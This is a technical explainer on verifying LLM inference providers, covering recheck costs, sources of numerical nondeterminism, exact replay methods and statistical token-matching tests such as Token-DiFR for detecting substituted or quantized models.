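In a test with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, an Apple M4 and an Nvidia RTX 5090 produced 1,240 identical internal values out of 3,584. When one side ran a quantized version, only 29 were identical. With the thresholds Wang and colleagues chose, the system caught 99.85% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1.9% of honest runs.

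The paper supports its cost claim with several figures that measure different things:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 1% | Prompt tokens as a share of all tokens. This leaves out the output tokens, which the verifier also has to process |
| 2.6% (33 of 1,278 milliseconds) | Waiting time while verifiers work in parallel, each on one segment |
| 0.78% of inference time | Probably hashing, signatures and random draws, which a separate table puts at 0.80% |

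The formula behind the first figure cannot correctly measure the computation required. It gives 1% only when the answer is 99 times as long as the prompt. It gives 80% for the paper's own speed test, which used 512 prompt tokens and 128 output tokens.

The second figure is a real measurement, but it measures delay rather than total machine time. If the network split the model into three segments with two verifiers each, six machines would each work for 33 milliseconds, for a total of 198 milliseconds, or about 15% of the inference time. These numbers of segments and verifiers are hypothetical, though they would fit the ten machines in the test. The share may be higher for a commercial host, because the test reports the time for a single request, and decoding is least efficient when a chip serves few requests at once.

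The 1% claim is therefore about how long a user might wait for verification to finish when many machines share the work. It gives little information about the total computing that verification requires.

Prefill takes little compute, which can also help a dishonest provider. The provider can generate an answer with a small model and then run the large model over it once, which produces genuine internal values for text the large model did not generate. Wang and colleagues therefore compare tokens as well as internal values.

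### What one recheck costs

The cost of a recheck depends on how the provider's original cost was divided between the two phases. Suppose prefill made up a share $s$ of that cost, decode made up the rest, and prefill is $a$ times cheaper per token. The verifier has to process the prompt again at full cost but processes the answer at the cheaper rate, so a recheck costs

$$r = s + \frac{1-s}{a}$$

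times as much as the original request. If prompts account for 20% of the cost, decoding for 80%, and prefill is four times cheaper, then $r$ = 0.2 + 0.8/4 = 0.4. A recheck costs 40% of the original, and checking 1% of traffic adds 0.4% to the provider's computing bill.

It is often easier to start from token counts. With $P$ prompt tokens and $O$ output tokens, the same formula becomes

$$r = \frac{P + O}{P + aO}$$

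The 40% example corresponds to a prompt and an answer of equal length. At that length, a threefold advantage would put the cost of a recheck at 50%, a fivefold advantage at 33% and a tenfold advantage at 18%. The length of the prompt matters at least as much. These results assume a fourfold advantage:

| Request | Prompt tokens | Output tokens | Cost of a recheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short question, long answer | 100 | 1,000 | 27% |
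| Equal lengths | 500 | 500 | 40% |
| The request in VeriLLM's speed test | 512 | 128 | 63% |
| The law firm's summary | 1,500 | 500 | 57% |
| Long document, short answer | 5,000 | 500 | 79% |

The case in the last row is not unusual. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2025) note in *Speculative Prefill* that prompts in real traffic can be ten times as long as the answers.

The cost of each recheck matters little to a large provider that checks a small random sample. Rechecking 3,000 requests out of 17 billion a day costs almost nothing, whether each recheck costs 27% or 79% as much as the original request. The cost matters a great deal to a laboratory that wants to verify every answer before releasing it, because rechecks at 40% of the original cost would add 40% to its computing bill.

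The computing is also cheap for a customer. Based on Erdil's figures, prefill for Llama 3 70B costs about $0.22 per million tokens at 50% utilisation if an H100 rents for $2 an hour. Rechecking 3,000 summaries like the law firm's, at 2,000 tokens each, would cost about $1.30. The real bill would be higher, because the firm would have to rent at least two H100s to hold the model and pay someone to set it up.

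The verifier has to keep its chips busy to achieve these low costs. In a pass over a single 150-token record, an H100 would spend more time reading the weights than doing arithmetic. The verifier can avoid this by batching several short records, which is easy because nobody is waiting for the result.

### When prompts are cached

Many requests begin with the same text, such as a long system prompt or the earlier part of a conversation. Providers can store the key-value cache for that text and reuse it instead of processing the text again. At the Gemini Pro prices above, cached input cost $0.40 per million tokens, compared with $4 for uncached input.

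A verifier that starts from scratch doesn't get this discount. If cached tokens really cost the provider a tenth as much as new ones, rechecking a request with 500 cached prompt tokens and 500 output tokens would cost 49% as much as the original request, up from 40%. With 5,000 cached prompt tokens, it would cost 220% as much.

The verifier can't rely on the provider's cache because it may contain the error or substitution the verifier is looking for. The cache may also have expired. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* lists Anthropic's prices for storing a cache for five minutes or one hour, while a verifier might not pick a record to check until days later.

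The verifier can build its own cache for a system prompt that appears in many of its records. It can also check every reply in a conversation in one pass, but only if the provider's software left the earlier text unchanged between exchanges. If a conversation has ten exchanges, each with a 200-token question and a 300-token reply, checking the replies separately means processing 27,500 tokens, because each check repeats everything that came earlier. One pass over the final transcript processes only 5,000 tokens and gives the logits for all ten replies. The ten replies don't count as ten independent samples, since the same fault could affect all of them.

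### Long contexts

A long context makes decoding more expensive because the chip has to read a larger key-value cache for every new token. Erdil gives the example of Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters. Its cache takes up about 360 kilobytes per token of context, so at 100,000 tokens the chip has to read 36 gigabytes of cache for each new token. The weights take up 244 gigabytes, but each read of them serves the whole batch. In a batch of more than seven such requests, reading the caches takes longer than reading the weights. At $2 an hour for an H100, the cache reads alone cost about $6 per million output tokens.

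This widens the gap between decode and prefill, but it doesn't always reduce the accelerator time a recheck needs relative to the original run. If the context is long because the user uploaded a long document, most of the work is in processing the prompt, and the verifier has to repeat all of it. Suppose the prompt has 100,000 tokens and the answer has 1,000. Even if an output token took 20 times as much accelerator time as a prompt token, a recheck would take 84% as much as the original run. The verifier saves the most when the model wrote most of the context.

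Prefill's advantage over decoding also depends on the model's design. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache and does more arithmetic in exchange. According to Erdil, arithmetic often limits decoding in such models at contexts as short as 10,000 tokens. The arithmetic units are then no longer idle waiting for data from memory during decoding, so prefill has less of an advantage.

### Large serving batches

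A provider with many simultaneous users can narrow the gap by decoding for more of them at once. As *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) explains, as long as memory speed is the limit, doubling the batch halves the cost per token. In Erdil's simplest formula, with a balance point of 300 requests and a prompt as long as the answer, the results are:

| Requests decoded together | Prefill's advantage per token | Cost of a recheck |
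|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 times | 18% |
| 75 | 4 times | 40% |
| 150 | 2 times | 67% |
| 300 | None | 100% |

These numbers leave out the key-value cache and the delays between chips, both of which preserve some of prefill's advantage even in large batches. The verifier uses the same resources per token in every row and only the provider's use changes, so a recheck looks least demanding when compared with an inefficient provider.

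Many recent models use a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only some of the weights. If each token uses one-eighth of the experts, chosen at random, a batch of 32 tokens will still need nearly 99% of them. The chip has to read almost all the weights but does much less arithmetic with them. The provider therefore needs larger batches to keep its chips busy, whereas a verifier can easily put thousands of tokens into one pass. For such models, prefill should keep its advantage at batch sizes that would eliminate it for an ordinary model.

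### Hidden reasoning

Some models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and many providers hide all or part of it. The reasoning tokens are part of the output. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* notes that Google's output charges for Gemini cover thinking tokens as well as the answer.

Suppose a model reads a 500-token prompt, writes 4,000 tokens of reasoning and gives a 500-token answer. If prefill is four times as fast per token as decoding, rechecking everything takes 27% of the original computing time, compared with 40% if the model had answered directly. The percentage is lower with reasoning because decoding makes up more of the original work. The recheck still takes five times as long as it would for the direct answer, because the verifier has to process 5,000 tokens instead of 1,000.

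The verifier can't save money by leaving out the reasoning, because the model generated every word of the answer with that reasoning in its context. A laboratory can take the reasoning from its own logs, and an inspector can require the provider to record it. A customer who sees only the final answer can't reconstruct the reasoning, and so can't recheck the answer this way even if the model's weights are public.

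## Why honest reruns differ, and when they can be made identical

The logits from a prefill recheck rarely equal the provider's exactly, even when both sides ran the same model, because of rounding. Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the sum. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 1,000 + 4 + 4. Working from left to right, it gets 1,004, rounds that to 1,000, adds the other 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

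*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) gives a more extreme example, in which a program added the same eight numbers in random orders and got 102 different totals, although their true sum is zero.

A logit is the result of many long sums, so adding the numbers in a different order usually shifts it slightly. The shift only matters when two tokens are nearly tied. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which one logit was 24.5 instead of 24.625 at the 280th step of an answer. That reversed the order of two candidate tokens, and the rest of the answer was different as a result.

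### What changes the order of addition

A GPU carries out each operation with a small program called a kernel. To save time, a kernel can divide a long sum among different parts of the chip and then add up the subtotals. How it divides the sum determines the order of addition.

The number of pieces each sum is split into often depends on the batch size. Splitting sums into more pieces keeps the whole chip busy when there are few requests, but a large batch provides enough work without splitting. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different logits depending on how many other people are using the server.

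An honest rerun can differ because the server is handling different requests from other users, which no user controls. A server that received exactly the same requests at the same moments would give the same answers. Thinking Machines Lab argues that many engineers were mostly wrong to blame the unpredictable order in which a GPU's parallel parts finish, because multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives the same result to the last bit.

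The lab got the 80 different Qwen3 answers by running the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". The most common complete answer appeared only 78 times. When the lab switched to kernels whose results don't depend on the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

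These differences change wording much more than quality. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, gave a smaller Qwen3 model 1,319 school maths problems at three levels of server load, using the serving program SGLang. The text changed for 790 problems and the final answer for 33, but accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%.

Batch size is only one source of benign noise. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, measured several others:

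| What differs between runs | Why the result changes | What Cankaya found |
|---|---|---|
| GPU type | Chip generations add different numbers of products at a time and approximate functions such as exponentials differently | H100 and H200 chips agreed exactly. A100, A40, L40S and H100 chips all differed from one another |
| Software version | A new version may choose different kernels | Moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 of CUDA, Nvidia's GPU software, changed internal values by 1–5%. Moving from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on an A100 |
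| Splitting each layer across chips | Each chip computes part of a sum, and the chips then combine their parts | A small effect, similar in size to that of batch size |
| Giving whole layers to different chips | It doesn't, because the chips only pass finished values along | Identical results on one, two and four A100s |

Expert routing can cause larger differences. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small part of the network chooses which experts process each token. Baker and colleagues note that some systems send a token to another expert if its best one is busy with other requests. Different weights then process the token, so the result differs by more than rounding error. Even without such a rule, rounding could presumably change which expert the network chooses when two have nearly equal scores.

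### Making the provider's arithmetic repeatable

Batch-invariant kernels add up a request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. For example, when the model attends to 1,000 earlier tokens, an ordinary kernel might split them into four equal groups on a quiet server and leave them in one group on a busy one. A batch-invariant kernel always uses a fixed group size, such as 256 tokens, which gives three full groups and a last group of 232.

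Making reruns identical slows inference. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a server running the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers normally, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one. Xin and colleagues found that the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per output token as the standard modes, although the largest gaps came from overloaded servers with growing queues.

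Their own system, Detent, keeps most of the fast kernels and fixes only the settings that would otherwise vary with the batch. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as the standard modes on Llama 3.1 70B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3. The provider has to tune those settings for its expected traffic. With settings tuned for chat, the Qwen model took up to 4.17 times as long on long documents as it did with settings suited to them. These are the developers' own measurements, but they suggest that repeatability need not slow inference as much as the built-in modes do.

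A provider can also keep the ordinary kernels and fix the shape of the batch. BlockLock pads requests to standard lengths and always processes the same number of them together. Qi and colleagues report that this took only 0.5–0.8% longer than ordinary batching in PyTorch. But reruns are guaranteed to match only if they use the same batch size, and the batch size on a busy server changes constantly.

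Baker and colleagues list six obstacles to repeatable inference, with a remedy for each:

| Obstacle | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | Record the seeds |
| Expert routing that depends on other requests | Rerun the whole batch |
| Rounding that depends on the order of addition | Use whole-number (integer) arithmetic |
| Sums too large for the number format | Let them wrap around instead of stopping at the maximum |
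| Different rounding rules on the two sides | Agree on one rule |
| Hardware errors | Repeat any computation that shows a large discrepancy |

Integer addition is exact, so the order doesn't matter as long as every intermediate result fits the format. Suppose a format holds integers from −128 to 127, and a chip computes 127 + 50 − 50. If the chip caps results at 127, working from left to right gives 127 and then 77, while subtracting first gives 127. If results past 127 wrap around to −128 instead, both orders give 127.

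Integer arithmetic would let the two sides use different chips, provided they also round divisions in the same way. But the provider would have to convert the whole model, including its intermediate calculations, and the converted model would behave slightly differently from the original. Baker and colleagues call the remedies relatively straightforward but don't test them.

### LLM-42

LLM-42, a system from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, lets the server generate text at full speed and corrects the differences afterwards. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, describe the following loop:

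1. The server generates a fixed number of tokens, say 32, in the ordinary way.
2. It runs them through the same model again in one parallel pass. This pass always has the same shape, so it always rounds in the same way.
3. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, takes the next token from the checking pass and discards the rest.
4. It replaces the cached values from step 1 with those from the checking pass, then continues generating.

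Users see only the tokens that have passed, so the same request always gets the same answer. The prompt needs no correction because the server processes it separately from other requests.

The server has to regenerate more tokens when it checks more at a time, because it discards everything after a mismatch. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, it had to regenerate 6.8% of tokens when it checked 32 at a time and 46% when it checked 256 at a time. But short checks are inefficient, like any pass over only a few tokens, so Gond and colleagues check short stretches of several requests together.

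LLM-42's advantage over batch-invariant kernels is that only requests that need repeatability go through the loop. In a batch of 11 requests, one of which needed it, SGLang's deterministic mode cut the server's output from 931 tokens a second to 415, while LLM-42 cut it only to 911.

LLM-42 does less well when every request must be repeatable. Xin and colleagues adapted it to a newer version of SGLang and found that its median response time in this case was about four to five times that of Detent, their own system. They were testing a competitor, but their adaptation performed within 1.1% of the official version in online tests.

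The check in LLM-42 runs on the provider's own server, so it proves nothing to an outside verifier, who would still have to recompute the answer.

### Replaying an ordinary server exactly

Cankaya argues that providers mostly don't need these changes, because common serving software already gives identical results if the provider has logged the weights, the hardware and software set-up (including any custom kernels) and the batch size at each forward pass. If the server mixes prefill and decode in one pass, the provider also needs to log the phase and length of each request.

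He tested unmodified copies of vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers on rented Nvidia GPUs, mostly with 10,000-token texts. The models came from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families, in formats from 16 bits down to 4. With all conditions fixed, repeated runs were bit-for-bit identical, including on several mixture-of-experts models at about 120,000 tokens. In one comparison of seven GPU products, all ten runs on each product matched. The text of neighbouring requests didn't affect the results either.

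The exceptions involved some models with weights stored as integers. Kimi K2 Thinking gave different results on repeated runs, and so did one version of Qwen3 8B when Cankaya turned off a particular kernel. He traced the problem to kernels that convert the weights back to floating point and use atomic addition, which adds numbers in whatever order the parts of the chip finish. Storing weights as integers therefore doesn't mean the arithmetic is done in integers, and it can even make results less repeatable.

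Evidence suggests that the list of exceptions is longer. Qi and colleagues ran one prompt repeatedly on an H100 with nothing else in the batch, and the answers varied until they turned off the default attention software from Nvidia's cuDNN library. Xin and colleagues report that kernel choice can depend on how much text each request in the batch has accumulated, as well as on the number of requests. A log of batch sizes alone may therefore not be enough, even when the server isn't mixing the two phases. A verifier should test the provider's exact set-up before treating a mismatch as evidence of cheating.

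### Reproducing a GPU's rounding on another processor

Exact replay normally requires the same type of GPU that the provider used. Cankaya also built an emulator that runs on CPUs and reproduces a GPU's rounding step by step. It copies the order in which each GPU adds products and looks up the GPU's approximate exponentials in a 4-gigabyte table covering every possible input. It also needs a catalogue of the kernels that Nvidia's software chooses for different matrix shapes.

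He tested the emulator on Qwen3 4B. It exactly matched the A100, L40, L40S and H100 on the feed-forward block, one of the two main parts of a model layer. On attention, the other main part, it matched all 71 million values he compared on an A100 for a 4,000-token text. He tested the complete model only against an A100 and only on texts of 32 and 250 tokens.

The emulator fails on some short texts on the H100, where Nvidia's software uses secret kernels that Cankaya has not modelled. At 100 tokens, 37.9% of the values from one operation were wrong. The emulator covers only Nvidia chips. It doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, although he expects they need no new kinds of arithmetic. *Hawkeye* (2026) takes a similar approach to matrix multiplication. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) instead changes the kernels so that three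 generations of Nvidia GPU give identical results for a model's linear layers, its main matrix multiplications.

Emulation is slow, but it may be fast enough for a verifier that checks only a sample of outputs. Cankaya considers 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each to a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. Redoing the arithmetic within a day would take about three high-end CPUs, or about 30 after he allows for at least a tenfold emulation overhead. His largest case, with 32,000 requests of 100,000 tokens each, would take about 275 CPUs before that overhead and thousands after it.

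In that calculation, Cankaya also counts the 3,200 requests as independent checks, although they come from 50 batches of 64. That many independent checks would give the verifier a 96% chance of catching a provider that misreports 0.1% of its records. If the provider misreports whole batches, the verifier has only 50 independent checks and about a 5% chance.

### Whether exact replay keeps the prefill saving

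On an ordinary server, a prefill rerun doesn't exactly reproduce the numbers computed during decoding. Prefill and decode use different matrix shapes and often different kernels, so they round differently. Cankaya tested whether a prefill rerun on the same type of chip could reveal the batch size used in decoding. It could not, because a wrong batch size changed the result by only 0.98 times the background difference.

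To reproduce every bit, the verifier has to process the prompt and then go through the answer one token at a time, using the logged batch size at each step. It can feed in the recorded tokens, but not all at once.

The verifier also has to fill the batch. If it reruns one request from a batch of 136 and fills the other places with dummy text, it does roughly 136 requests' worth of decoding to check one answer. Rerunning the whole batch and checking every answer is more efficient, but then the verifier needs the other users' prompts too.

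Batch-invariant kernels can preserve the saving if they also round the same way in prefill and decoding. For attention, Thinking Machines Lab says the model must add up the numbers for the 1,000th token in the same order whether the previous 999 are already in the cache or arrive in the same pass. Xin and colleagues tested this on three models. They generated 512 answers with fixed seeds on each, then recomputed the probabilities from the finished text, and the probabilities matched bit for bit in every answer. In a separate training experiment with standard software, only 1.0–47.7% of tokens matched, but the recomputation also used a different program from the server.

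The table compares the methods for a prompt and answer of equal length, again assuming that prefill costs a quarter as much per token as decoding. The percentages are rough estimates.

| Method | What the verifier reruns | Cost of a recheck | Cost to the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical comparison | One prefill pass | 40% | Logging |
| Exact replay of an ordinary server | The prompt, then every decode step at the logged batch size | About 100% if every place in the batch is useful, otherwise more | More detailed logging |
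| Batch-invariant kernels that round alike in both phases | One prefill pass on the same set-up | About 40% | 4–17% more time per token with Detent, usually far more with the built-in modes |
| LLM-42 | The prompt, then the answer in passes of the fixed shape | Probably close to 40% if the verifier groups its checks | Depends on the share of requests that need it |
| Integer arithmetic | One prefill pass | About 40% | Converting the model |

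The LLM-42 row is an inference from the design. The fixed-shape passes determine every token the user sees, so a verifier should be able to skip the fast generation. Gond and colleagues did not test this.

The extra computation needed for exact replay matters mainly to a laboratory that checks every answer before release. Such a laboratory would have to double its computing instead of increasing it by 40%.

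### Exact replay or statistical comparison

Cankaya argues for exact replay, in which a single wrong bit is a failure, because any tolerance gives a dishonest provider room to cheat. If a verifier accepts an answer in which 2% of tokens don't match, the provider can choose which tokens those are and use them to encode a hidden message. Statistical methods can limit how much information leaks this way, but can't reduce it to zero. The provider could also alter its software or add undeclared requests to a batch, and blame the small numerical changes on noise.

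Comparing tokens alone would miss most small changes, since such changes rarely alter which token is chosen. Cankaya therefore suggests that the provider also commit to a hash of the model's internal values at the last layer and last token, which depend on nearly all the computation before them. A matching hash would support the provider's claims about its chips, software and batch sizes as well as its model, but only for details that affect rounding. Batch-invariant kernels make rechecks take less compute but hide the batch size, which an inspector looking for undeclared work might want to know.

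Statistical comparison requires much less information and cooperation. The verifier doesn't need the provider's exact chips, old software versions or private kernels, and an honest provider doesn't fail because someone forgot to log an update. But it is less sensitive. When Cankaya replayed A100 runs on an H100, using the wrong 4-bit format produced a difference 26.7 times the normal gap between the two chips, while using the wrong batch size produced a difference 1.08 times that gap, which is practically undetectable.

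A customer can't use exact replay, because hosts don't publish their batch sizes or kernels. A laboratory can if it controls its software closely enough, and an inspector can if the rules require the provider to keep the detailed log. Either could run a prefill comparison, which takes less compute, on a large sample and save exact replay for suspicious answers and a small random subset. The random subset is needed because a provider that keeps its deviations within the statistical tolerance would never look suspicious.

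## Judging a match from the tokens and a shared seed

In a statistical comparison, the verifier has to decide whether the provider's tokens differ from its own results by more than benign noise would explain. Knowing the seed makes this much easier, because it usually leaves only one believable token at a given position where there might otherwise be several.

### How the seed determines each token

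The Gumbel-Max trick picks the token with the highest logit after adding random numbers that follow the Gumbel distribution. To draw one of these numbers, the computer uses the seed to generate a number $u$ between 0 and 1, then calculates

$$z = -\ln(-\ln u)$$

A $u$ of 0.5 gives 0.37 and a $u$ of 0.99 gives 4.60. Most draws are small, but an occasional large one lifts an unlikely token to the top. The noisy score of token $i$ is

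$$v_i = \ell_i + T z_i$$

With this distribution, each token wins exactly as often as its probability requires. At T = 1, the chance that token $j$'s noisy score is below some value $x$ is $\exp(-e^{\ell_j - x})$. To win with a score of $x$, token $i$ needs every other token to score less than $x$. Adding up over all values of $x$ gives its total chance of winning:

$$\Pr(i \text{ wins}) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{\ell_i - x} \exp\Big(-e^{-x} \sum_j e^{\ell_j}\Big)\, dx = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

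This is the usual formula for the token's probability at T = 1.

### Scoring a single token

Token-DiFR, short for "token divergence from reference", is a score that Karvonen and colleagues designed to measure how far the provider's token was from winning. The verifier computes the logits in a prefill pass, regenerates the random numbers from the seed and subtracts the claimed token's noisy score from the highest one:

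$$\delta(t) = \max_i v_i - v_t$$

Here is an invented case with three candidates at T = 1:

| Token | Logit | Random number | Noisy score | Token-DiFR if the provider claims this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.1 |

The verifier expects B. Token A has the highest probability (57%), so a verifier without the seed would find it believable. With the seed, A is believable only if benign noise on the provider's machine shifted the two logits by a combined 0.3. If the provider claimed C, the shift would have to be 2.1.

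Gaps that large are rare in honest runs. When Karvonen and colleagues generated and checked answers with Llama 3.1 8B on the same type of chip, only about one token in 1,000 scored above 0.12, and one in 10,000 scored above 1.93. When the provider's copy had 4-bit weights, one token in 100 scored above 1.04.

Those figures leave out tokens that the verifier's top-k or top-p filter would have removed. These tokens get an infinite score. This happened to 0.04% of tokens in the honest run, when a token was at the very edge of the filter, and to 0.92% with 4-bit weights. A single infinite score would make the average infinite, so the verifier caps every score. With a cap of 3, a batch of 1,000 tokens with one filtered token and 999 perfect matches has an average score of 0.003.

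A wrong temperature also changes the score. At T = 0.5, the random numbers in the example count for half as much, so the noisy scores become 2.05, 1.95 and 0.15, and A has the highest. A provider that promised T = 1 but ran the model at 0.5 would return A and score 0.3.

At temperature zero, sampling uses no random numbers, and the score is the gap between the highest logit and the claimed token's logit. Karvonen and colleagues point out in the ICML 2026 version of their paper that a customer can therefore check any host of an open-weight model today, without the host's cooperation, by requesting answers at temperature zero. A dishonest host could get around this by using the genuine model only for those requests. At other temperatures, customers can run the check only if the host lets them set the seed and uses a sampling method they can copy. A verifier with logged seeds can check any past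 request, which suits laboratories and inspectors.

### Other ways of sampling

The inverse probability transform needs a different score because benign noise slightly shifts the boundaries between the tokens' intervals from 0 to 1. The verifier allows for this by centering a normal distribution on the draw's true value and calculating how much of that distribution falls within the claimed token's interval.

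In the "capital of France" example, the token changes from "Paris" to "the" when the draw reaches 0.831. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. A draw of 0.835 should give "the", but there is a 34% chance that noise would give "Paris" instead, so either token is plausible. At a draw of 0.9, the chance of "Paris" is practically zero.

For samplers too complicated for a formula, Karvonen and colleagues suggest simulation. The verifier adds small random errors to its logits, runs the provider's sampling method 1,000 times with the logged seed, and counts how often the claimed token comes out.

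Verifying output from speculative decoding requires more information from the provider. In the common version, a token can come from the draft model, from a redraw after a rejection, or from an extra draw after the large model has accepted the whole draft. The provider would have to log which of these produced each token, and the verifier would have to run the draft model too. Karvonen and colleagues describe how to do this but have not tested it. This gap is important because many providers use speculative decoding.

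### From scores to a verdict

One token rarely settles anything, so the verifier averages the scores of many. It must first find out what averages honest runs produce:

1. Decide which set-ups are acceptable, such as the promised weights on either of two chip types.
2. Generate answers to ordinary prompts on each of them, with known seeds.
3. Recompute the answers in prefill on one reference set-up and score every token.
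4. Draw many random batches of, say, 1,000 tokens and average the capped scores in each batch.
5. Set the threshold so that only a chosen share of honest batches exceeds it. For a false positive rate of 1%, that is the average that 99% of honest batches stay below.
6. Score 1,000 of the provider's tokens in the same way and flag the batch if its average is above the threshold.

The batches in steps 4 and 6 need to be the same size, because averages over larger batches vary less. The test flags only scores that are too high, because a provider whose set-up exactly matches the verifier's will score lower than most honest providers and shouldn't be suspected for it.

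Karvonen and colleagues suggest a simpler method than testing many set-ups. The verifier keeps one reference set-up and deliberately makes a small change to it, such as storing the key-value cache in 8 bits instead of 16. It then accepts any provider that scores no worse than the altered version. A provider that secretly makes the same change will also be accepted, so the method only works if the verifier doesn't mind that change.

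### How well the test detects faults

Karvonen and colleagues tested Token-DiFR on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The reference configuration was vLLM on an H200 chip with 16-bit weights, a temperature of 1, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 50. Each model answered 2,000 prompts, with up to 512 tokens per answer, in nine configurations. One was the reference, and four were honest variations with different chips or software. The other four each had one fault: 4-bit weights, an 8-bit cache, a temperature of 1.1 or the wrong seed. The paper reports about a million tokens per configuration, but its tables list roughly 380,000 to 810,000.

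The share of tokens that matched the verifier's prediction was high even in the faulty runs:

| Provider's run | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, H200 | 99% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Honest, A100 | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Honest, Hugging Face software on H200 | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Temperature 1.1 | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| 8-bit cache | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| 4-bit weights | 92% | 92% | 93% |
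| Wrong seed | 76% | 79% | 85% |

The paper's general claim that over 98% of tokens match therefore holds for the two smaller models but not for every honest run of the largest one. Even with the wrong seed, at least three-quarters of tokens matched, because at most positions one token is so likely that it is sampled whatever the random draw. Matching tokens reveal almost nothing about the provider's model, so the test needs many tokens to detect a fault.

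To measure detection, Karvonen and colleagues used the AUC, which is the chance that a random faulty batch scores higher than a random honest one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Since false alarms are costly, they also calculated a stricter AUC that only counts thresholds with a false positive rate below 1%. These are the stricter values for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models:

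| Tokens per batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.537 | 0.499 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.587 | 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.498 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.498 |

The paper's headline result is that Token-DiFR detects 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, with an ordinary AUC of 0.9993. By the stricter measure, a verifier needs closer to 1,000 tokens for near-perfect detection on this model. Detecting an 8-bit cache typically took 1,000–5,000 tokens across the models, and on this model the stricter AUC was still 0.930 at 3,000 tokens.

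One or two of the law firm's 500-token summaries might therefore be enough to expose 4-bit weights, while an 8-bit cache could take two to ten or more. In practice, detection may take somewhat more summaries than these figures suggest, because Karvonen and colleagues drew their batches at random from the tokens of many answers, and tokens within a single answer resemble each other. For example, a contract summary full of stock phrases has few positions where the two versions of a model would disagree.

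Mixed routing also makes a fault harder to find. If a host sends one request in ten to a 4-bit copy, the average score rises only a tenth as much as it would if every request went there. Random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of tokens, so the verifier would need roughly 100 times as many tokens, or 30,000 instead of 300. It can avoid much of this increase by scoring each answer separately, if the answers are long enough.

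Averaging all the scores can also miss rare bugs. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that, for 1% of tokens, picked at random from the top 2 or top 32 candidates, ignoring their logits. Using the average score, they detected both versions on Llama 3.1 8B with fairly small batches but missed the top-2 version on Qwen3-30B-A3B. When they set all but the highest 0.01% of scores to zero before averaging, they detected that version perfectly with 10,000 tokens. A laboratory worried about a fault like Anthropic's missing top token would want to use this second average as well.

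The best cap depends on the fault too. A low cap is better for quantization, which causes many moderate discrepancies, and a high cap is better for rare bugs, which cause a few huge ones. In these experiments, a good choice of cap reduced the number of tokens required by more than a factor of five. A verifier doesn't know which fault it is looking for, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend running several versions of the score side by side. This takes little extra computation once the logits are available, but it increases false alarms. Five independent tests, each with a 1% false positive rate, would together flag nearly 5% of honest batches.

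### Why mixed hardware hides small changes

The temperature column in the table above never rises above chance because Karvonen and colleagues pooled honest runs from H200 and A100 chips for comparison, and Qwen3-30B-A3B behaves differently on the two. An honest run on an A100 disagreed with the H200 verifier on about 3% of tokens, while raising the temperature to 1.1 on an H200 changed only about 1%. A threshold high enough to pass the honest A100 run will also pass the H200 run at the wrong temperature.

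When Karvonen and colleagues calibrated the test on H200 runs alone, it detected all four faults on this model within a few thousand tokens. The two smaller models didn't have the problem, since their honest runs looked much the same on every chip. The researchers could not tell whether the larger model's variation comes from its mixture-of-experts design or from the software that runs it.

The Hugging Face run was noisier still. Its average score was 0.06, against 0.05 for 4-bit weights, with filtered tokens left out of both averages. Karvonen and colleagues excluded this run from their main pool because they considered the difference too large to treat as noise. When they included it, the test was also poor at detecting an 8-bit cache. It still detected 4-bit weights, probably because the filters would have removed 1.1% of the tokens in the 4-bit run and only 0.2% in the Hugging Face run.

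The verifier therefore has to choose which differences to accept, and this determines what the test can detect. A verifier that knows which chip produced each answer can set a separate threshold for each type of chip. But the provider then has a reason to claim it used the noisier chip, which gets a looser threshold, so the verifier would need independent evidence of which chips the provider used.

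### Checking without the seed

If the seed isn't available, the verifier can use cross-entropy, which measures how surprising each token is given the verifier's logits:

$$\text{cross-entropy}(t) = -\ln p_t$$

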